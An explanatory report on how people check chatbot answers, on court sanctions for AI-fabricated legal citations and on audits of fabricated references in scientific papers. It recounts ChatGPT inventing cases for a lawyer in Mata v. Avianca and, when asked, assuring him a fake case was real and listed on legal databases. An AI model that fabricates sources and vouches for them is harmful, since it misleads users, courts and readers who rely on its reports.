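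Sources did better in this experiment, reducing agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raising agreement with right ones by six. But links also reassured people who hadn't opened them. Participants' confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 when a wrong answer came with links, although they opened a link in only 28% of those cases. Several said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. All the links in the experiment led to real and relevant pages. Real products also produce invented or unsuitable links, which might reassure people just as much without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

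Opening a link roughly doubled the time people spent on a question, from 1.1 minutes to 2.1, but often didn't help them catch Theta's errors. When Theta was wrong, 37% of those who opened a source reached the right answer, compared with 24% of those who had sources but didn't open them. People who opened a source and still answered wrongly may have skimmed the page or looked for something that agreed with Theta.

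Whether a product should show sources alone or add an explanation depends on how often its assistant is right. The table's figures imply that adding an explanation leads to more correct final answers if the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. Today's products usually exceed that rate, so a designer who counts only correct answers would include the explanation. A designer worried about rare, serious errors would have reason to leave it out, because people rejected more wrong answers when they saw only the sources.

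### Admitting doubt

A chatbot can also express doubt in its wording. In a test reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied 88% of the time on answers that began "I'm sure it's" and 4% of the time on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

The effect was much smaller when people also had a full answer and links. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's search chatbot, half of which were wrong, and a fourth group had no AI. One of the three groups saw first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") in half its answers, and another saw impersonal doubt ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

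When the chatbot expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% when it expressed no doubt, and the share of correct final answers rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Half the chatbot's answers were right, so these averages imply that people accepted about 67% of wrong answers when no doubt was expressed and about 52% with first-person doubt, while accepting around 95% or more of right answers in both groups. This split is approximate because the published averages come from a statistical model, but it suggests that first-person doubt made people more careful without making them reject good answers.

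People who saw the impersonal wording agreed with 71% of the answers that expressed doubt and 85% of those that didn't, but they were no more accurate on the doubtful ones. They must have rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones. This is to be expected, because the researchers had attached the doubt to answers at random. An expression of doubt helps a reader choose what to check only if it appears more often on wrong answers.

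The group without AI did best, answering 74.2% of questions correctly. Nearly all of them (93%) searched the internet, compared with 19% of the group that saw the chatbot's answers with no expression of uncertainty. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected, and current chatbots are much more accurate. Saving effort can't fully explain why people with the chatbot searched less, because they spent longer on each question (2.1 minutes against 1.6).

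Designers also have a commercial reason not to use first-person expressions of doubt, even though that wording worked. Participants who saw it were less willing to use the system again than those in either of the other two groups that had access to the system.

### Three ways to help someone check

Workers who use AI to extract facts from documents often have to check each one, and Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids for doing so. They gave 162 people from the general public 15 facts each to check, taken from three articles about endangered animals, and made about 30% of them false. A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the fact in a keyword search, and the rest saw a language model's explanation of why the fact was right.

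Overall accuracy was similar, at 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanation. The similarity hides a large difference in the kind of mistake. Given that about 70% of the facts were right, the published rates of acceptance and accuracy imply roughly the following:

| Aid | Time per fact | Right facts accepted | Wrong facts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 74% |
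| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 40% |

People checked facts fastest with the explanation but missed most of the errors. The explanation also raised their trust in the AI that had extracted the facts, although they trusted the explanation itself no more than others trusted the article or the paragraphs. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each fact, so a model told to argue both sides might do less harm. Even with that instruction, the model described some facts as wrong in its explanations.

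People given paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected the most correct facts, perhaps because the paragraph sometimes lacked the supporting sentence. This problem grows as the AI improves. If 97 facts in 100 were correct and people behaved the same way, those given paragraphs would reject about 15 correct facts and catch two or three wrong ones, while those given explanations would reject two correct facts and catch only one wrong one.

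Irons and colleagues replaced participants who mostly ignored the aid, so their experiment tests the aids on people who use them. In a real product, many people wouldn't open the aid. Showing the passage next to the claim by default would avoid that problem. Warren and colleagues' interviewees also preferred excerpts to bare links, because excerpts take less effort to check.

### A friendly tone

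Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied whether people check more when a search engine is one click away. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right half the time, and earned £0.10 a question. They could use any website, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used one that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis.

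The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. Someone who would otherwise agree half the time would agree about two-thirds of the time. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong, though the evidence for this is not strong. Only seven participants mentioned tone when explaining how they decided what to trust.

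More people checked the chatbot's answers in this experiment than in the others. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a website other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 never did. The search button, the payment and the tracking may all have encouraged checking. But visiting more of these websites didn't make people more accurate. The researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict, and many participants seem to have stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot.

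### Whether warnings work

The easiest protection to provide is a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies to find out what is known about assistants that carry an organisation's name, such as a company's service chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. They ran no experiments themselves. They found very little research on such assistants in real use, and most of the evidence comes from search tools, quizzes and simulated advice.

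General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. In one trial, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't see it. In another study, a message about AI's unreliability reduced people's general trust in AI but not the influence of particular false statements. A third study, by Bo, Wan and Anderson, tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. All three measures reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

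Another measure, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer, had mixed results. Warren and colleagues report that it made people reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. In a search tool tested by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), colour-coded highlighting helped people find errors and make more accurate decisions. The results may differ because of how well the highlights matched the actual errors. Blanchard and colleagues found, in tests on three kinds of task, that describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its mistakes. For example, the warning "This assistant often confuses adult and child doses" gives a parent something specific to check, which a general warning like "AI can make mistakes" does not.

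### Do people check when it matters?

People may save their checking for answers that matter. If so, low average rates of checking aren't a concern, since most answers aren't worth checking. The survey offers some support for this, since 79% of respondents thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. In the experiment, people also trusted the medical answers less than the gardening ones.

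Only 38.9% of respondents named high stakes as a reason for checking. Participants' extra caution about medical answers doesn't seem to have helped them spot errors. They gave lower ratings to correct and incorrect doses alike, and Warren and colleagues found no sign that they were better at telling right from wrong answers about doses than about plants or physics.

People's accounts of selective checking can differ considerably from their behaviour. When Yazan and colleagues asked 199 participants how they had decided what to trust, 115 described checking some answers and not others. Only 54 visited ordinary websites for some questions but not others, though some of the remaining participants may have varied their use of AI tools. Differences between participants, rather than between questions, explained nearly all the variation in checking.

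Participants checked selectively to some extent, as they were somewhat more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. They were also less likely to agree with the chatbot on those questions, but the drop was about the same whether it was right or wrong. Participants rated the difficulty after answering, so some ratings may reflect what they had found.

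None of this disproves the reply, because every question in that experiment was worth the same £0.10. The medical questions that participants answered in *I'm Not Sure, But…* weren't about their own health, and none of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review compared high-risk topics with low-risk ones. A proper test would record how the same people check a recipe and a prescription when the outcome matters to them. Until someone runs one, designers have no good reason to assume that users will catch the dangerous errors.

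### How much duty a warning can transfer

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a source for 25% of wrong answers, and those who did were 13 percentage points more likely to end up with the right answer. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives 100 customers a wrong dose, each time with a link to the leaflet and a reminder to check it. At the experiment's rates, and if opening the source accounts for that whole difference, the links would lead about three customers to the right dose. Customers will probably take more care over a dose than over a question about Brazil, but even if checking helped ten times as many, about two-thirds would still have the wrong dose.

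The warning is still worth printing for customers who do check. But it does little to shift the duty of checking to users, because the pharmacy can predict that many of them won't act on it. Whether such a warning protects a company in court is a separate question. When the pharmacy decides how accurate the assistant must be, it should count only the checks customers make in tests of the actual product. Testing the model alone isn't enough. In a trial with 1,298 people that Blanchard and colleagues describe, three models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

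The pharmacy can do better than a warning by showing the leaflet's dosing table next to the answer and withholding any dose that a verifier can't match to the leaflet. Customers remain responsible for what only they can check, such as whether the weight they typed in is the child's current one.

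## Fabricated cases in court filings and the lawyer's duty to check

A lawyer who files a document without checking it usually breaks a rule, because courts treat the signature on a filing as a promise that the signer has looked into its claims. Since 2023 judges have applied this duty to text written by chatbots, and have explained in their rulings what a check involves and who has to make it.

### Mata v. Avianca, step by step

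Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had stopped the clock, and they needed earlier decisions to support this. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca*, described what they did in an order of 22 June 2023:

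1. Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work but had no licence to appear in that court, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. His firm's research service gave limited access to federal decisions, and he assumed that ChatGPT was a "super search engine". Each time he asked for more cases, it invented more.
2. On 1 March his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had looked over the style and grammar but had not read any of the cases.
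3. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the brief.
4. In April the judge, who could not find several of the cases either, ordered LoDuca to supply copies. LoDuca gained a week by falsely claiming to be on holiday, then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of them, from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a lawsuit over a man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.
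5. On 4 May the judge ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. On 25 May Schwartz admitted for the first time that ChatGPT had supplied the cases.

The lawyers eventually conceded that six of the cases did not exist. Schwartz submitted screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". ChatGPT replied that it was, and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. His first statement implied that this answer had misled him before he filed the papers. His second statement dated the question to after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

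The model's answers to Schwartz were worthless as a check because the same model had invented the case. Free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation offered a better check. Schwartz knew of them, and he had looked for *Varghese* and found nothing. He told the court he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get.

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion.

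### Why no new law was needed

The lawyers had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates chatbots. Anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Castel wrote that a fake opinion is not existing law. The rule applies regardless of who or what drafted the filing. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

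Castel sanctioned the lawyers for bad faith, though people often retell the case as a fine for using ChatGPT or for careless research. Sanctions in that court require bad faith when the judge raises the matter without a request from the other side. Castel found it in LoDuca, who signed without making any inquiry, and in Schwartz, who kept quiet after failing to find *Varghese*. He wrote that sloppy research would have been unreasonable but not bad faith. When the opponent asks for sanctions, unreasonable conduct is enough, but the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

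The rule therefore requires lawyers to check before signing and to correct the filing once they have reason to doubt it. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had confessed in March or April.

Whether a lawyer's inquiry is reasonable depends on the source the lawyer relied on. In January 2026, a federal judge in California declined to punish lawyers who had cited a non-existent criminal case, because they had relied on Bloomberg Law, a research service that had reported the case.

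### How many cases there have been

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) mentions a ruling, eight days before the one in Mata's case, about a person without a lawyer who had filed several fake citations. Both rulings are in a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and lecturer, started in 2025. It listed 149 decisions in early June of that year and 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal software company Vaquill (2026) reports a total of 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 American decisions. The latest count, 2,334 on 23 November, is from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

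The growth may have ended. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Part of this decline probably reflects the delay before decisions reach the database. If the quarterly figures go by date of decision, 944 of the listed decisions date from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them after 2025 ended. He will presumably find more from this autumn too.

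The pace of additions suggests that some of the fall is real. Charlotin was adding five or six decisions a day in December 2025, but only about 3.4 a day between 10 October and 23 November 2026. The slowdown could also mean that he had less time for the work, which he had told Bloomberg Law was "starting to feel a bit too much".

Charlotin counts a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material that AI invented. An opponent's allegation is normally not enough. The count therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, those in cases that settled before a ruling, and those the judge did not mention. Judges do not always check for fakes. In one Kansas case, the judge warned a litigant without establishing whether the brief contained any, and Charlotin's own checking program then found at least two.

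Even published decisions are hard to count. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June 2026, when Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Counts could also be too high, because in most entries from January 2026 the use of AI is inferred from the mistakes, and lawyers got citations wrong before chatbots existed.

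### Who files them

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis, Riana Pfefferkorn examined the lawyers in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices she identified, half were solo practices and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side submitted the fabricated material in 56% of the cases and the defendant's side in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

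These figures do not show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn says small and solo practices dominate the profession, and she did not compare their share of the fakes with their share of all filings. Large firms may also catch more fakes internally because they have more staff and better research services. She may still be right that the figures reflect overworked lawyers without support staff, who have the most to gain from a chatbot and the least time to check its output.

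Five of the lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days, so getting caught evidently does not always change a lawyer's habits.

Pfefferkorn found no prosecutors in her sample, but some have appeared in later cases. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently after an AI answer came up in an ordinary internet search. People can now pick up a fake case from a search engine without using a chatbot.

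### Drafter, signer and supervisor

For many American filings, an out-of-state lawyer writes the brief and a local lawyer licensed to appear in that court signs or files it. Courts agree that the local lawyer has a duty to check the brief, but they differ on how heavily to punish a failure to do so.

In June 2026, Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, removed all four lawyers from a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer and the city of Aberdeen after both sides had filed invented authorities, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports. Mondaq's *All Lawyers in Action Removed From the Record for Misuse of AI* adds that she fined the two out-of-state lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from her district for two years. The fines totalled $8,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both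 Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026), which implies another $2,000 for the local lawyers. The local lawyers had put their names to other people's work, and Aycock called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubber-stamp".

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers at fault but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The late arrival seems a poor excuse, since a lawyer who has no time to check a brief can ask for an extension or refuse to sign. Accepting the blame is a better reason for leniency, because it spares the court a long inquiry like the one in *Mata*.

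A judge can also give each lawyer a different penalty. In January 2026 a Pennsylvania federal judge punished a lawyer from the drafting firm and a local lawyer, who had both signed papers containing at least eight false citations. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group.

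Under Rule 11, a law firm also shares liability for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, and the firm that represented Mata could not show any such circumstances. In July 2025, a federal judge punished three lawyers at the large firm Butler Snow but not the firm itself, because it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. In June 2026, a New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500.

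A firm's policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output can protect the firm without protecting anyone else. One of the Mississippi lawyers ignored such a policy at her firm, according to News From The States.

### When the client pays

The harshest sanction of 2026 fell on a client. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, a solo practitioner three times filed papers containing non-existent cases or misattributed quotations. Judge Katherine Polk Failla concluded that he "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes", as Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports. She entered default judgment against Affable Avenue, so the company lost without a decision on whether it was in the right. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026),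 the company's remaining remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

A sanction that falls on the client gets the lawyer's attention, and it may be the only one left after repeated warnings. But the client had no practical way to check the citations and had paid the lawyer to do it. Fines, removal from the case and referral to the body that licenses lawyers fall on the lawyer, who could have caught the fabricated cases.

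Most penalties are far smaller, and they vary with what the lawyer does after someone finds the fakes. Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases in *After the Hallucination* and found that judges set a baseline by the seriousness of the error. How far they go beyond it often depends on whether the lawyer hides the error, delays or blames others. Arguing that most of a brief is sound does not help. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, in which counsel protested that 90% of the citations were accurate and the court still imposed a $5,000 penalty for the fakes.

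Judges also disagree about how severely to respond to false citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that in a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy appeal, the majority responded to a brief full of them with a reminder to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. In May 2026, an Indiana judge cut a recommended $7,500 sanction to $2,000, citing guidance from the Seventh Circuit.

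### Writing the duty down

Professional bodies and courts have since restated the duty for AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the association's existing model rules on competence, candour and supervision to AI. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, but lawyers may not rely on AI output alone and must review it before submitting it to a court. Managers must set clear policies on AI and ensure that staff receive training. The opinion is advisory because each state adopts and enforces its own rules.

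In England, the High Court's *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025 covered two proceedings. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on the client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, and that the duty is the same when somebody else did the research. It compared this duty to that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. It also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and listed penalties from public criticism to referral to the police.

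*Ayinde* covers all three roles more plainly than Rule 11 does. The judgment addressed this kind of internet search more than a year before the prosecutor's, but did not prevent it. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October 2026.

Florida's Supreme Court put the duty to check into the rules for filings in late May 2026. Anyone filing there must now verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. Such a rule helps because it makes people confirm a specific fact each time they file, so nobody can plead ignorance of what chatbots do. The wording leaves unclear whether "accurately cited" means only that the name, volume and page are right, or also that the case supports the argument.

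### Real cases, false descriptions

Invented cases, like dead links, are the easiest errors to catch. The others take progressively more legal knowledge:

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Varghese*, in Mata's lawsuit | Looking up the name and citation together |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Five in one Nevada filing, January 2026 | Searching the opinion for the words |
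| Real case that does not support the point | A case about companies, cited on the rights of people without lawyers | Reading the opinion |
| Case that a later court overturned | One in a Georgia appeal, January 2026 | A citator, a tool that lists later decisions |

Even the first check needs care. ChatGPT's citation for *Varghese* leads to a real page in a real volume of court decisions, but a different case appears there. A program that looked only for the volume and page would have accepted the citation. Castel attached the fake opinion to his order as an exhibit, and the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days, but until then a search would have found *Varghese*.

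In April 2026, a man without a lawyer argued in a Brooklyn filing that courts excuse people without lawyers for misunderstanding local procedure, and cited a 1986 decision. The judge looked up the decision and found that it involved only corporations (New York State Courts, 2026). The case exists and its citation is correct, so a rule that required only a real case and a correct citation would not have stopped him.

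A lawyer's correction can also leave the more serious error in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery in which the defendants pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

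Charlotin's database suggests that courts rarely catch subtler errors in filings that contain no fabrications. Of 50 decisions dated 9 to 23 January 2026, 47 involved at least one invented authority or document. Nearly half (24) involved a false quotation, a misdescribed source or overturned law, but only three of those involved no invention. The more likely explanation seems to be that a missing case prompts the judge to read the rest of the brief closely, while a brief whose cases all exist gets no such reading, though it may be that chatbots seldom make subtle errors alone. If better tools have caused the recent fall by supplying real cases, some of the fakes may have been replaced by errors that the database mostly misses. Products that search real case law also make mistakes, so lawyers still have to open the cases they cite.

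### Have sanctions failed?

About 90% of the decisions in the database at the end of 2025 were issued that year, two years after *Mata* made the danger widely known. At first glance, fines do not seem to deter lawyers. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make them pay attention.

The arithmetic partly supports her. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, each takes two minutes to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so the check costs $200. Suppose also that the check would find every fake and the court would notice any that remained. A $5,000 fine then makes the check worthwhile only if the chance that the brief contains a fake is above 4%. With a good model the chance may be lower than that, and courts do not notice everything. But an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opponents who found their fakes, and at that amount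 the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

A lawyer who files fabricated cases risks losing clients and reputation as well as paying a fine, so most lawyers will find checking worthwhile. But a lawyer who weighs only these risks ignores the hours the opponent and the judge spend searching for the fake cases, and the chance that the client may lose the case. Making the lawyer pay the opponent's costs corrects for this more directly than a fixed fine.

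The rise in fabricated cases may not mean that sanctions have failed. Lawyers are using AI more, so the number of fakes could rise even while the rate per filing falls. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer trainees at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) calls the known cases "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation, and Charlotin does not think there are that many either. Counts have now started to fall, but he attributes this mostly to better technology, so the fall is not evidence that sanctions work.

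Other proposals would make the check harder to skip. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists Shay Elbaum's proposal to require anyone citing an unpublished case to attach a copy. That would force most people to look for the case. A determined or very trusting filer could still attach an opinion written by a chatbot, as Mata's lawyers did, although reading a few paragraphs of theirs was enough to expose it. Pfefferkorn suggests that every state require training and that every court require lawyers to declare that they understand AI's fallibility. She expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and file fakes anyway.

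### People without a lawyer

Measures aimed at the legal profession do not reach people who represent themselves, the largest group submitting fabrications to courts. Pfefferkorn left out 160 American cases in which such people had submitted the fakes, more than the 114 she analysed. By June 2026 they accounted for about 60% of the American cases in the database. They have no licence to lose and no firm to supervise them, and many use a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer.

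Rule 11 also applies to people without lawyers, since its text names any "unrepresented party". In one order on a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judge told a woman without a lawyer that she had to comply with the rule whether or not she had used AI. But the rule requires only an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, and judges usually expect less of someone with no legal training. In another order on the tracker, the court was lenient with the plaintiff, but it required her to certify any future use of AI and warned that the leniency would not continue.

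Charlotin's January entries show the same pattern. Of the 28 cases involving people without lawyers, 16 ended in a warning and three in a fine or an order to pay costs. A few had much worse outcomes, including a Texas case in which the plaintiff faced a recommendation of permanent dismissal.

The main harm to people without lawyers is that they may lose a good case by arguing it from law that does not exist. Leniency about fines does not prevent this, and a warning after the filing comes too late. Almost anyone can look up whether a case exists, and Free Law Project, the organisation behind Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking citations against real court records. Deciding whether a real case supports an argument is much harder without training. Courts could help people without lawyers by automatically checking every filing and returning a list of the citations that match nothing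 before a judge reads the filing. These people would still need someone who can read a judgment to help them with the harder check, and they often asked a chatbot because they had no such person.

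## Fabricated references in scientific papers and arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv, a website where scientists post preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed), now bans authors for one year if they submit a paper containing "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Dietterich (2026), the chair of its computer science section, announced the ban on 14 May 2026 and gave two examples of such evidence: references to works that don't exist, and remarks left behind by a chatbot, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year, arXiv will take papers from those authors only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them.

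The ban rests on an older principle: by signing a paper, each author takes full responsibility for everything in it, however the authors produced it. Using a language model is therefore not an offence, and neither is an honest mistake in a reference. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm each case before arXiv imposes the penalty, and that authors can appeal.

The announcement came in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, as Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out. Two months later, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work from them first only in some cases, typically three papers. Because the penalty is heavy, arXiv should publish its terms in one place.

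A reference to a non-existent work doesn't always prove that the author used a language model. One paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cited a non-existent article on depth estimation that had already appeared in the reference list of someone else's preprint. A model may have learned the reference from that preprint, or the authors may have copied it by hand. They failed to look the article up in either case, but arXiv's rule is about unchecked model output, so it may not cover a reference copied by hand.

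### How many references don't exist

The largest audit covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took them from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences and law) and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. They searched for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works are missing from all three, so an untraceable title proves little by itself. But the untraceable share had been fairly stable until late 2022, and Zhao and colleagues counted only the rise since then:

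*estimated fabrications = number of references × (untraceable share now − untraceable share before chatbots)*

By August 2025 the rise was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend held to December, the four archives received 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The method estimates a total without identifying which references are fabricated, so it can't support a case against any particular author.

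In an audit published in The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues looked for individual fabricated references. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, reports that the team checked 97.1 million references in articles from PubMed Central's Open Access collection published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles.

In this audit, one in 277 biomedical articles from the first seven weeks of 2026 had at least one fabricated reference. This often-quoted figure does not cover arXiv. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the biomedical share as one in 458 for 2025 and one in 2,828 for 2023. The nearest figure for arXiv, from Zhao and colleagues, uses a looser test. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references are untraceable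 rose by 3.6 percentage points, or about one paper in 28.

The two audits' figures differ widely even for PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references there for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in three years. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) partly explains the gap by comparing the methods. Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number, so it missed any invented reference that had neither. The method of Zhao and colleagues is affected by anything that has made titles harder to trace since 2022, so their total could include real works whose titles a model reworded. They call that total a lower bound, but I would treat it as a rough estimate and trust the count by Topaz's team as a minimum.

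Small faults in an audit can produce more false detections than there are real fabrications. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a phantom citation rate of 17% in surveys of language-model research. When the researchers checked the source files of 50 surveys, they found that about 0.14% of references were fabricated. The rest of the 17% came from the way they had extracted and classified citations.

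### How RefChecker works

In July 2026, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, described a free program, RefChecker, that looks for fabricated references. Suppose a paper cites "Efficient Neural Network Pruning Using Iterative Sparse Retraining" by Shuang Li and Yifan Chen, 2019, an example from the program's documentation, Russinovich's *RefChecker*. The program goes through these steps:

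1. It reads the reference list, usually with a language model's help, and splits each entry into title, authors, year, place of publication and any identifiers or links.
2. It looks for the work in five databases of scholarly publications.
3. It marks the entry as suspicious if no database has it, if its DOI or arXiv number belongs to a different paper, or if its link is broken. With three or more authors, it also does so if fewer than 60% of the names match. A year that is off by one, or a variant of the conference's name, isn't enough.
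4. For suspicious entries, a language model searches the web. It has to find a page devoted to the work, because a mention in another paper's reference list doesn't count.
5. If the model finds a likely source, the program compares the entry's title, authors and year with that source.
6. It rates the entry as likely, uncertain or unlikely to be a fabrication.

No database has the pruning paper and the web search finds nothing, so the verdict is "likely".

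The rule in step 4 matters because fabricated references are getting into the search tools people use to check references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them.

Russinovich and colleagues ran the program on accepted papers from four conferences. They counted a reference as fabricated only if the work doesn't exist or its author list is substantially wrong. In 2025, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two likely fabrications. One of the scans cost about $0.04 a paper.

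That result is very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose a paper has 50 references, all real, and the program wrongly calls 0.7% of real references likely fabrications. The expected number of false alarms per paper is 0.35, and the chance of two or more is

$$1 - e^{-0.35}\,(1 + 0.35) \approx 0.05$$

which is one paper in twenty. False alarms probably don't explain the whole result, since several conferences also showed an increase after ChatGPT appeared, but a checker has to be extremely accurate before a figure like this means much.

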